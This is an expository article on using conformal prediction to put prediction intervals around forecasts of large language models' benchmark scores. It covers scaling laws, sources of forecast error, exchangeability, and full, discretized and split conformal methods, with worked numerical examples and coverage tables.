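# Conformal prediction intervals for benchmark forecasts of large AI models

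## What is forecast, and what a conformal interval promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a single-number forecast into an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from 1998 onwards. It works with any forecasting rule, good or bad, and makes one assumption about the data, called exchangeability. It is useful to developers and evaluators of large AI models, who often forecast a model's score on a test before the model has been trained or tested, and usually give one number.

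In a typical case, a developer has trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), knows their scores on a mathematics test, and wants to forecast the score of a 70-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with public data in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They gathered the scores of 285 language models on 12 tests, then forecast the scores of Llama-3-70B, Qwen-2-72B and several other models after removing them from the data and leaving in their smaller versions.

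A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and a model's benchmark score is usually the share of them it gets right. The target model is the one whose score the developer wants to forecast, here the 70-billion-parameter one. The forecaster is the fitted rule that produces the forecast. Very often it is a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation that went into training. The best-known example, the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, reads

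L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and L the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The developer picks the five constants E, A, B, a and b so that the curve passes close to the losses of past models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data grew.

Classical scaling laws predict loss, not benchmark scores, and Cai and colleagues object that these laws reveal little about the abilities people care about. They instead explain every benchmark score by four hidden skills (mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning). These skills vary with model size and data, from a starting level that differs between model families, which are groups of models that share architecture, data and training method. Other forecasters work without fitting a curve to model size.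 *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), for example, treats models and benchmarks as the rows and columns of a table and fills in missing scores from the known ones.

### Three separate costs

Training is the most expensive step, and each training run gives the forecaster only one data point, so there are few points to work with. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) describe the usual approach, which is to fit a curve to cheap small runs and then predict the loss at scales that are too expensive to run. Of the five public collections of language-model runs they analysed, the largest held about 400 runs and the smallest held 35 after they restricted it to a single dataset.

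Fitting the forecaster takes compute of its own, but very little when the forecaster is a curve. Bryant and Liu refitted every curve 200 times on resampled data to get error bars. The four-skill forecaster is slower to fit, with 20,000 optimisation steps for each fit and five random starts for each setting, but its input is still only a table of scores. Refitting takes far more compute when the forecaster is itself a large model. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) concerns predicting benchmark scores from descriptions, a task where the natural forecaster is a language model. If a developer fine-tunes one for this task, each refit means fine-tuning it again, so a few hundred refits are infeasible.

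Running the benchmark is another cost, since it involves putting every question to the model and grading the answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* aims to reduce this cost for models that already exist but lack some benchmark scores.

Conformal prediction never requires anyone to retrain the target model, the AI model whose score is being forecast. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a version of the method that retrains "the model" for every possible value of the unknown answer, but there "the model" means the forecaster. Readers who come from AI development may take it to mean a new 70-billion-parameter training run for each candidate score. The method does require past cases, each a model with a known score, and having too few is an equally serious problem however quickly the forecaster can be refitted.

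### An interval for the curve and an interval for the score

The developer wants a prediction interval, which describes where a new observation will fall, such as the score that the 70-billion-parameter model will get. A confidence interval describes how uncertain a fitted quantity is, such as the height of the scaling curve at 70 billion parameters. Confidence intervals are easier to produce, and people sometimes report them instead of prediction intervals.

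The usual way to compute a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the past runs and reports the spread of the predictions. Bryant and Liu warn against using this spread as the uncertainty of a forecast, because it narrows as past runs accumulate, even if the curve has the wrong shape, and leaves out the scatter of individual runs around the curve. In one of their experiments, they fitted the Chinchilla law to the lower-compute training runs of small networks that read handwritten digits, then forecast the loss of the tenth of runs that used the most compute. Over 200 refits, the typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.331, which means missing the true loss by a factor of about 1.4. For 95% of refits this error was between 0.328 and 0.334, a range much smaller than the error itself.

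Cai and colleagues compute true prediction intervals. Their procedure draws plausible values for the forecaster's constants, then a plausible starting level for the model family, and then a score from the bell-like (beta) distribution that the forecaster assigns to a model of that ability. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the drawn scores as the interval. Without the last draw, the result would be a confidence interval for the expected score. That draw accounted for most of the width, so a developer who omitted it would have been far too confident. Nearly all of the intervals contained the observed score, but their validity depends on the assumed distributions being about right. Conformal prediction drops that assumption and sets the width from past errors.

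### Where forecast errors come from

Part of the error comes from the benchmark's questions, which are a sample of all the questions someone could have written. Another sample would have given a different score. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1−p))/√N, which *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) uses for its logic puzzles. A score of 70% on 198 questions therefore has a standard error of 0.458/14.07, or about 3.3 percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 63.5% to 76.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Asking the same questions again helps much less. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, splits the standard error into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from variation in the answers to each task, and repeated runs shrink only the second part.

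Some of this sampling error cancels in forecasting. If every model answers the same 198 questions and the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and a forecaster fitted to those scores makes predictions that already reflect the shift. The error that doesn't cancel comes from a particular model happening to do well or badly on particular questions.

Two training runs with the same recipe, size and data but different random seeds also produce different models (the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an account of a fine-tuning project, reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question benchmark and about twice as much variation between training runs. Many published error bars leave out this variation. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that each of its models comes from one seed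 and that a retrained model could score outside the stated interval.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), by contrast, identifies question sampling as the main source of uncertainty and reports a spread of less than half a point across three seeds. The two findings are compatible because the seeds in *VANTAGE-Bench* affected only repeated tests of one finished model, whereas the fine-tuning project trained a new model each time.

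How much training runs differ also depends on the benchmark. In eight runs of a 410-million-parameter model, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) found the most noise on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. On these three multiple-choice tests, the model rates the wrong options almost as probable as the right one, so a small change can flip its answer. Averages can also hide rare large differences. Bryant and Liu examined 18 settings that an earlier study had trained more than once. The repeats agreed closely in most settings, with a median spread in loss of 0.027, but in three the spread was between 0.17 and 0.36, as large as the forecast error of any curve they tried on that collection.

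The remaining error comes from the forecast itself. The curve may have the wrong shape, its constants may be estimated from too few runs, or the model family may behave unlike the others. The shape alone can matter a lot. On small language models trained on children's stories, the Chinchilla law's forecast of log loss was off by 0.167 for the runs that used the most compute, while another curve fitted to the same data was off by 0.079.

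A conformal interval starts from the gaps between past forecasts and the scores that the benchmark then reported. Each gap already combines the effects of all these sources, and the interval does not separate them. The interval is therefore for the reported score, including the effect of luck, and not for the underlying ability that an endless test would reveal.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

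Conformal prediction first needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a case fits the forecaster. The most common choice is the absolute error |Y − f(X)|, where X is what the developer knows about a model (its size, data and family), f(X) is the forecast and Y is the actual benchmark score.

The guarantee also needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though they aren't independent, since each draw changes what is left. For benchmark forecasts, exchangeability means that only chance decided which model is the new case. A developer who uses errors from small models to forecast a much larger one strains this assumption, because anyone who saw the sizes could pick out the new case.

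Even with exchangeable models, the errors can fail to be exchangeable. Suppose the developer fits the forecaster to all past models and then measures its errors on those same models. The fit has made these errors small on purpose. The new model had no part in the fit, so its error will tend to be larger, and as Chen, Chun and Barber (2017), in *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference*, point out, an interval built on the fitted errors will contain the truth less often than intended. The simplest remedy is to keep some past models out of the fitting and measure errors only on them. These form the calibration set. (The alternative, full conformal prediction, includes the new case in the fit with a guessed score, and repeats the fit for every guess.)

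Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the errors on n calibration models and Sₙ₊₁ the still unknown error on the target model. Assume for now that no two errors are equal. If the n+1 errors are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so Sₙ₊₁ has each rank from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1). The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).

The developer cannot sort a list with an unknown entry, but this turns out not to matter. The new error is among the k smallest of all n+1 exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n known ones. Call that known error q. Then

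P(|Y − f(X)| ≤ q) = k/(n+1)

and since |Y − f(X)| ≤ q means the same as "Y lies between f(X) − q and f(X) + q", the interval f(X) ± q contains the true score with probability k/(n+1). To reach a coverage of at least 1 − α, say 90% with α = 0.1, the developer sets k to (1 − α)(n+1), rounded up.

With 19 calibration models, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 6 points and the forecast is 71%, the interval runs from 65% to 77%, and its coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. The "+1" matters when there are few models. With ten calibration models, the rule above takes the tenth smallest error, for a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+1", it would take the ninth, and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%. With eight models or fewer, k is larger than n, and no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

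Rounding makes the coverage overshoot by at most 1/(n+1). Ties, which are possible when every score is a multiple of 1/198, can only raise it further. The argument does not require an accurate forecaster, normally distributed errors or a large n. With a poor forecaster, the intervals keep their coverage but are wider.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over repetitions of the entire exercise, each with a new set of calibration models and a new target model. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. But a developer has only one calibration set and one target model, and wants to know how reliable the interval is for those.

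By bad luck, the models in the calibration set may all have been easy to forecast, which makes q too small for every later use. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, assuming that cases are independent, the forecaster was fitted on separate data, there are no ties, and (1 − α)(n+1) is a whole number. It is a beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n+1) and α(n+1). With 19 models and a 90% target, average coverage is 90% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 999 models the standard deviation falls below one point, but nobody has that many comparable training runs.

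Coverage can also differ between kinds of cases. Intervals that contain the true score for 95% of ordinary models and 45% of the hardest tenth still have 90% coverage overall. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured similar unevenness on exam questions, where the method returns a set of answer options instead of an interval for a score. Overall coverage stayed within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 settings, but for one of the models at the 90% target, coverage by medical subject ranged from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. Some of that spread is noise. The lowest English figure, for microbiology, comes from 74 questions and is the worst of many subjects. But the lowest Arabic figure, for surgery, comes from 128 questions and is more than four standard errors below the target, which is hard to attribute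 to chance.

The guarantee for one benchmark does not cover several at once. A developer who puts 90% intervals around twelve benchmark scores of the same target model should expect one or two misses on average. The misses may well occur together, since a model that scores above its forecast in mathematics will often do so in science too.

Separate 90% coverage at every model size would be better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no method can guarantee this for a quantity that varies continuously, such as training compute, without further assumptions or intervals too wide to be useful. A forecaster can instead sort the cases into a few groups and take q from the errors within each group. The guarantee then holds for each group, but each needs at least nine calibration models of its own for a finite 90% interval. Thirty past models divided evenly over four size classes would give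 seven or eight per class, which is too few.

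## Full and discretized conformal intervals

Holding out some past models as a calibration set makes the errors comparable, but leaves fewer models for fitting the forecaster. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, fits the forecaster to all the past models and the target model together, so that the fit favours none of them. Since the target model's score isn't known yet, the developer tries every possible score for it.

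For each trial score y, the developer takes five steps:

1. Add the target model to the n past models, with y as its score.
2. Refit the forecaster to all n+1 models. Write f(X; y) for its new prediction for a model with description X.
3. Compute the error of each past model, Rᵢ(y) = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ; y)|, and of the target model, Rₙ₊₁(y) = |y − f(Xₙ₊₁; y)|.
4. Find Q(y), the k-th smallest of the n past errors, where k is again (1 − α)(n+1) rounded up.
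5. Keep y if the target model's error is no larger than Q(y).

The remaining trial scores form the prediction set. One of the trial scores is the true one, and in that refit all n+1 models have their real scores and enter the fit in the same way. Their errors are therefore exchangeable, so the rank argument applies and the set contains the true score with probability at least 1 − α. The refits at wrong scores don't affect coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, but they do affect the set's width. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proved that coverage here also exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1) when there are no ties.

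The fitting procedure must treat all n+1 models alike, as ordinary curve fitting does. Giving extra weight to past models that resemble the target model violates this requirement, as does training on the past models first and then adding the target model in a short final update.

### An example with nine models

Suppose nine models have taken a ten-question benchmark and scored 20, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 60 and 70%. The forecaster is the average of all scores. A tenth model, the target, can score only multiples of 10% from 0 to 100%, so there are eleven trial scores to test. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the developer keeps a trial score unless the target model's error is larger than all nine others. The nine known scores add up to 470, so the refitted average for a trial score y is 47 + y/10.

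| Trial score | Refitted average | Target model's error | Largest past error | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 | 27 | no |
| 10 | 48 | 38 | 28 | no |
| 20 | 49 | 29 | 29 | yes |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 | yes |
| 40 | 51 | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 50 | 52 | 2 | 32 | yes |
| 60 | 53 | 7 | 33 | yes |
| 70 | 54 | 16 | 34 | yes |
| 80 | 55 | 25 | 35 | yes |
| 90 | 56 | 34 | 36 | yes |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 37 | no |

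The prediction set runs from 20% to 90%. It is wide because the forecaster is crude and nine models are the minimum for a 90% set. Holding out even one for fitting would have left too few for calibration.

The refits make a difference here. The average of the nine past scores alone is 52.2, and the largest error around it is 32.2. An interval built from these figures would end at 84.4 and exclude a score of 90%. When the developer includes a score of 90% in the fit, the average rises to 56. This reduces the target model's error and increases the weakest past model's error, so 90% stays in the interval.

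### Infinitely many refits, with some exceptions

The table was short because the benchmark had ten questions. A continuous quantity such as loss has infinitely many trial values, and each needs its own refit, so the method would never finish if carried out literally.

For some forecasters, a formula gives the exact set without a refit for each candidate score. In the example, every error is a linear function of y, up to its sign. When y is above the average, the target model's error is 0.9y − 47, and the error of the model that scored 20% is 27 + 0.1y. The two are equal at y = 92.5, so if scores could take any value, the exact set would run from 20 to 92.5.

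Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to least-squares regression. Each prediction has the form a + by, where y is the trial score, so a trial score's membership in the set can change only where the target model's error equals that of some past model. Solving 2n simple equations finds all these points. The same calculation works for any forecaster whose predictions depend linearly on the scores, including nearest-neighbour averages and ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) uses the same linearity in a shortcut that takes about as much computation as a single split of the data.

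The Lasso is a regression method whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Its predictions are piecewise linear in y, and the slope changes only when a feature enters or leaves the model. Lei (2017), in *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy*, traces these linear pieces from a single fit to obtain the exact set, which is usually one interval but can be several. A grid of 100 trial values would require more than 100 fits for every new case.

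Scaling laws mostly fall outside these exceptions. In the Chinchilla law, predictions are linear in the past losses only if the developer fixes the two exponents beforehand and fits the other three constants by least squares. The matrix method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* comes close to an exception because it alternates between two sets of ridge regressions, one for models and one for benchmarks. Each step has a closed-form solution, but the full procedure is not linear in the scores.

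### How testing a grid can lose coverage

For other forecasters, the usual shortcut is to refit at a finite grid of trial scores. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, the developer applies the five steps to trial scores spaced evenly, Δ apart. The developer then adds a margin of Δ on both sides of each score that survives, because the edge of the exact set could lie anywhere up to the next grid point.

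The proof of coverage relies on the refit at the true score, but the developer runs that refit only if the true score is on the grid. Suppose a forecaster is fitted to several hundred past models, nearly all its errors are below 2 points, and it predicts about 65% for the target model. On a grid of 0, 10, 20 and so on, the nearest trial scores are 60 and 70. Both give the target model an error of about 5 points, so the developer rejects every score on the grid and gets an empty set, although 65 would have passed easily.

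The miss in this example occurs because the exact set is narrower than the gap between grid points. The set is a single piece, although Chen and colleagues write that such misses generally occur only when it has several separate pieces. The shortcut can also produce results that are too wide. Whenever it keeps anything, the result is at least 2Δ wide, which is 20 points on a grid of tens, however good the forecaster.

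Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, tested a subtler version that rounds the target's value when refitting the model but not when measuring the target's error. They simulated 100 past cases, used a grid of ten values, and fitted least-squares regressions with 20 to 100 features. With few features, this version worked about as well as a corrected method, but its coverage fell far below the intended 90% as the number of features approached 100. A regression with that many features passes almost exactly through all its data, including the rounded value, so the past errors are nearly zero while the target's error is about as large as the rounding.

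On real medical data with 442 patients, ten features and 100 grid values, the same kind of shortcut had 88.8% coverage, close to the target. The results differ because a single case can change some fitted forecasters more than others. Adding one run to the 400 training runs used to fit a five-constant curve will barely change it, so the shortcut is probably harmless there, but adding one model could shift the same curve a good deal if it was fitted to only nine.

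Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a correction that treats one past case at a time in the same approximate way as the case being predicted. It guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the intended coverage is 90%, and needs about n times as many refits.

### Rounding every score

Chen and colleagues restore the full guarantee by rounding the past scores as well, so that all n+1 models enter the fit in the same way. The target model's true score also rounds to a grid point, so the developer actually runs the refit on which the proof depends. Both of Chen and colleagues' algorithms refit once per grid value, using rounded scores for the past models and the grid value as the target model's score.

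In *conformal prediction with discretized data*, the developer also computes the errors from rounded scores, then keeps or rejects each grid value by the usual rule. Each grid value kept represents all the scores that round to it, so the set cannot be narrower than the range of scores that round to one grid value.

In *conformal prediction with a discretized model* (where "model" means the forecaster), rounding affects only the fit. For each grid value y, the developer computes Q(y) from the past errors, measured against the unrounded scores, and keeps the part of the interval f(X; y) ± Q(y) that rounds to y. The final set is the union of these parts, and it can be narrower than the grid spacing.

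The nine models from before show how much this can matter. Suppose the developer can afford only three refits and chooses the grid 0, 50 and 100. The score of 20 rounds to 0 and the other eight round to 50, which gives refitted averages of 40, 45 and 50. With a discretized model, the calculation is as follows:

- At 0, the largest error among the original scores is 30, so the interval is 10 to 70. Only scores below 25 round to 0, which leaves 10 to 25.
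- At 50, the largest error is 25 and the interval is 20 to 70. The part that rounds to 50 is 25 to 70.
- At 100, the largest error is 30 and the interval is 20 to 80. The part that rounds to 100 is 75 to 80.

The possible scores in these parts run from 10% to 80%, a range as wide as the one from eleven refits but ten points lower. Discretizing the data gives a much worse result on the same grid. After rounding, the weakest model is 40, 45 and 50 points from the three averages, while the target model's errors are 40, 5 and 50. The target model's error never exceeds the weakest model's, so the developer cannot rule out any of the three grid values.

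Both algorithms come with the same theorem. If the cases are exchangeable and the developer fixes the grid and the rounding rule without looking at the data, the set contains the true score with probability at least 1 − α, however coarse the grid. If the grid depends on the past scores, the guarantee becomes

P(Y in the set) ≥ 1 − α − P(the grid would have been different with the target model's score included)

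The proof uses the refit at the target model's rounded true score. A fixed rounding rule treats all n+1 models alike, so their errors in this refit are exchangeable, and the target model's error is no larger than Q with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the set contains the true score. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter argument for the discretized-model version, which is that rounding the data before a fit can be counted as part of the forecaster, so the algorithm is exactly full conformal prediction and the original theorem covers it.

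When the grid depends on the data, Chen and colleagues compare it with the grid the developer would have computed from all n+1 scores. That computation uses every model's score in the same way, so the argument holds whenever the two grids agree. The last term of the inequality subtracts the probability that they disagree.

### The simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on artificial data with 200 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. The true relation was slightly curved, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They used the Lasso as the forecaster and ran 1,000 trials each with n = 100 and n = 400 past cases. The coverage target was 90%, and the grids had 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 values.

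They compared five methods: an ideal interval that used the true relation and the true noise, a textbook regression interval that ignored that the Lasso had chosen its features from the same data, the grid shortcut, and the two discretized algorithms.

Both discretized algorithms reached at least 90% coverage on every grid at both sample sizes. The textbook interval covered less than 90% at n = 100 and came closer to the target at n = 400. The shortcut was accurate on fine grids but fell below 90% on coarse ones, particularly at n = 400, because more data shrank the forecaster's errors but not the gaps between grid values, as in the example with 60 and 70.

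The ideal interval was the shortest. The shortcut's intervals were somewhat shorter than those of the discretized algorithms, but they lack the same guarantee. At n = 100, the two discretized algorithms gave intervals of similar length, with discretized data giving slightly shorter ones. At n = 400, the discretized model gave far shorter intervals than discretized data. Rounding acts as extra noise in the scores, and a forecaster with 400 cases can average much of it away. An algorithm that also rounds the errors doesn't benefit from this averaging, because its intervals can never be narrower than the grid spacing.

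Collections of comparable AI models usually have closer to 100 cases than 400, and often far fewer, so the large advantage at n = 400 may not carry over. The simulation also drew its cases independently from one distribution, so it tests the effect of rounding but not what happens when exchangeability fails.

### Benchmark scores as a natural grid

People often place the grid between the lowest and highest past scores. Including the target model would change this grid only if that model set a new minimum or maximum. Under exchangeability, each of these has a probability of at most 1/(n+1), so the coverage guarantee drops by at most 2/(n+1). With 400 cases, that is about half a percentage point. With 19 past models, it is 2/20, or 10 points, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. With nine models, the guarantee is 70%.

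These are worst cases, since an interval can extend beyond the grid and still contain a record score. Chen and colleagues used such a grid in their simulation and found coverage of at least 90%, although the theorem guaranteed only 88% at n = 100. But a grid can exclude a score that full conformal prediction includes. In the nine-model example, a grid from 20 to 70 in steps of ten includes every past score. A target score of 90% would round to 70, where the refitted average is 54 and the largest past error is 34, so the interval ends at 88 and misses the target. Developers also tend to forecast models that they expect to beat all earlier ones, so scores above the old maximum will occur much more often than with probability 1/(n+1).

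A percentage score always lies between 0 and 100, so a developer forecasting a benchmark can fix the grid before looking at any data, which keeps the guarantee at 90%. Trimming the grid afterwards to the range of the past scores would make it depend on the data again. The developer can still use knowledge from other sources to choose the grid. On a test with four options per question, for example, the grid could start at 25%, the expected score from guessing, with lower scores rounded up to it.

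A benchmark of m questions, each marked right or wrong, has m+1 possible scores. If the grid contains all of them, no rounding is needed, and both discretized algorithms are identical to exact full conformal prediction. This takes 199 refits for a 198-question benchmark. For a 1,000-question benchmark, the exact method takes 1,001 refits, but a grid of whole percentage points takes 101 and a grid of five-point steps takes 21, with the same guarantee and usually a somewhat wider interval. Averaging several attempts at each question increases the number of possible scores, so a benchmark of 30 problems with four attempts at each has 121.

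Some scores have no natural limits. The table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* includes a Codeforces rating and two Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against one another. A developer can fix a wide range in advance and round ratings outside it to the outermost grid values, and the theorem still holds.

Percentages are bounded, so a symmetric interval around a forecast of 95% can extend past 100%. Truncating it at 100% doesn't reduce coverage, but errors also behave differently near the limits. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so benchmark scores near 0 or 100% have less room to vary, and most of that room is on one side. In *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2025) therefore recommend a different nonconformity score, which measures how far the actual result falls into either tail of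 a predicted distribution. The resulting intervals stay within the limits and can be asymmetric.

They also reduce the number of refits with a binary search. Starting from a trial score that survives, the developer repeatedly halves the distance to one that does not, first below it and then above it. For a 198-question benchmark this takes about 15 refits instead of 199. The search relies on the surviving scores having no gaps. Wu and colleagues found none in their simulations and applications, but they warn that gaps can occur in small samples. If one does, the search may stop at its edge and miss surviving scores beyond it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

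### Which forecasters can afford it

Refitting a scaling curve for each of 11 to 199 trial scores takes little compute. An exact interval for a 198-question benchmark needs about as many fits as Bryant and Liu ran on each curve for their error bars. Matrix methods also take little compute. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* compares 84 combinations of method and score transformation, each on three divisions of the data for each of ten random seeds, or 2,520 fits before any tuning.

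However, the developer must repeat the refits for each unknown score. The table in that study has 8,568 empty cells, so computing an interval for each with 101 trial scores would take about 865,000 refits. The four-skill forecaster of Cai and colleagues is slower, and 101 refits of it take about ten million optimisation steps for a single interval. That is feasible for one important target model but tedious for dozens.

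Full and discretized conformal intervals are difficult to compute when the forecaster is itself a neural network, because the developer has to retrain it for every trial value. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on the records of 3,225 training runs to predict a run's final loss from its full configuration. Even ten trial values would require ten fine-tunings for each new run, and loss has no natural grid from which to choose them. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which was trained on public model checkpoints to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, would also need retraining for every trial score.

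Such flexible forecasters may also gain little from the effort. If a network can reproduce every score in its training data, it will reproduce any trial score too. All errors are then zero, so the method excludes no trial score and the interval covers the whole range. Lei describes the underlying trade-off for the Lasso. A heavier penalty increases the errors but makes the fit less sensitive to a change in any one score, and an intermediate penalty gives the shortest intervals.

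One type of neural forecaster avoids retraining. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) presents MatrixFormer, a network that fills in a table of benchmark scores without changing its weights. A refit then means running the network once more on a table that contains the trial score. To prevent it from copying the scores it receives, the developer would have to hide each model's score in turn and predict it from the rest. With 19 past models, one new model and 101 trial scores, that makes 20 × 101 = 2,020 runs of the network, which still takes far less compute than fine-tuning. The guarantee would also require that the predictions not depend on the order of the models in the table.

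Refitting rarely takes much compute when data are scarce. A developer with 20 comparable models will probably use a curve or a small matrix method. Both can be refitted quickly enough for full conformal prediction, and both need every model for the fit. The fine-tuned forecaster of Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of runs for training, and they kept another 796 runs of similar size out of it. With that many runs available, holding out a calibration set reduces the forecaster's accuracy only slightly and makes refitting unnecessary.

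## Split conformal intervals from one fit and few models

Split conformal prediction fits the forecaster once and never refits it. For a coverage of at least 1 − α, there are five steps:

1. Divide the past models at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of n models.
2. Fit the forecaster f to the fitting set.
3. Compute the error of each calibration model, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
4. Take the k-th smallest error as q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
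5. Report f(X) ± q as the interval for the target model.

If the models are exchangeable, the rank argument gives the guarantee. The models used in the fit are not ranked, so the fit does not have to treat them alike. For example, a developer can fine-tune a network in stages, which would break the guarantee of full conformal prediction.

Papadopoulos and colleagues published the method in 2002. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), it was first called "inductive conformal prediction". Lei and colleagues, who called it split conformal prediction, thought that statisticians had overlooked it. They pointed out that nearly all of its computation goes into the single fit, after which the same q applies to every later target model. Intervals for the 8,568 empty cells in the score table of *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* therefore take one fit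 instead of about 865,000.

Splitting the cases leaves less data for both fitting and calibration. Lei and colleagues divide them into equal halves, so a forecaster with 30 past models has 15 for fitting the five constants of a Chinchilla curve and 15 for measuring its errors.

### The smallest useful calibration set

The interval is finite only if k is at most n, which Marques (2023) writes as n ≥ (1 − α)/α in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. This requires at least 4 calibration models for 80% coverage, 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, q is infinite by convention, and the interval for a benchmark score is the whole range from 0 to 100%, which is valid but uninformative.

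A better option with very few models is to lower the stated coverage. An interval set by the largest of n calibration errors has an average coverage of n/(n+1), so a developer with five calibration models can use the largest error and state a coverage of 5/6, or about 83%.

For a 90% interval with 9 to 18 calibration models, k equals n, and q is the largest error. One past model with an unusual result then sets the width of every later interval. With a 19th model, k stays at 18, so q is the second-largest error. Average coverage drops from 18/19, or 94.7%, to exactly 90%, and the intervals usually become shorter.

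These steps affect how to divide a small collection of past models. Splitting 30 models equally puts 15 into calibration, and using the largest of their 15 errors gives 93.75% coverage, more than the 90% the developer asked for. Calibrating on 9 models gives exactly 90% and leaves 21 for the fit. Calibrating on 19 also gives exactly 90% and makes the interval less dependent on one bad case, but it leaves only 11 for the fit.

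A symmetric interval can also be wider than necessary. If a scaling curve tends to forecast too low, most of the large errors are underestimates, but the interval extends equally far in both directions. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative that sets each end separately. The developer sorts the overestimates f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ to find the lower end and the underestimates Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ) to find the upper end, allowing each end a miss rate of α/2. For a 90% interval, the true score then falls below the lower end at most 5% of the time and above the upper end at most 5% of the time, which is a stronger guarantee than a total miss rate of at most 10%.

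A 90% interval whose ends are calibrated separately has a 95% limit at each end, so it needs at least 19 calibration models. A 95% interval needs 39. Suppose that among 19 models the largest overestimate was 4 points and the largest underestimate was 9. For a forecast of 71%, the 90% interval runs from 67% to 80%. With only 18 models, it would run from 0% to 100%. A developer who needs only an upper limit, for instance to check that a score will stay under a threshold, can get a 90% limit with 9 models.

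### How much one calibration set can mislead

The coverage from one small calibration set can be far from the average. Each calibration error has a percentile among all the errors the forecaster would make on such models. If the models are independent and there are no ties, these n percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The interval's coverage is the percentile of q, which is the k-th smallest of the n. Coverage therefore follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution for any forecaster and any shape of its errors.

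With nine calibration models and a 90% target, coverage is the largest of nine random numbers. It is below 80% only if all nine numbers are below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. With 19 models, coverage is below 80% only if at least 18 of the 19 numbers are below 0.8. The probability of this is 8%, the one in twelve given earlier. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Calibration models | Error used as q | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
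|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | 2nd largest | 20% | 8% |
| 39 | 4th largest | 14% | 3% |
| 99 | 10th largest | 6% | 0.3% |

Adding a calibration model can increase the risk of low coverage. With 18 models, q is still the largest error, and the chance of coverage below 80% is 0.8¹⁸, or 2%. With 19, q becomes the second-largest error, which shortens the interval but raises that chance to 8%. For the same reason, a calibration set larger than the minimum in Marques's table can still fail the table's test. The table correctly gives 14 as the smallest calibration set whose coverage is within 10 points of a 90% target with 95% probability, but 19 models fail that test, and 29 narrowly fail it. Coverage within 5 points with the same probability requires 128 models, and coverage within 1 point requires 3,448.

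Using the same error q for several forecasts also makes their hits and misses correlated. Marques derives the exact distribution of the number of hits when one calibration set serves a batch of future models, assuming only exchangeability. Suppose a developer calibrates on nine models and then forecasts ten new ones at 90%. If the ten results were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten scores fall inside their intervals and a 7% chance that three or more miss. With a shared q, the chances are 47% and 12%. Sharing q makes both very good and very bad batches more common, so three misses out of ten are only weak evidence that anything other than the calibration set was at fault.

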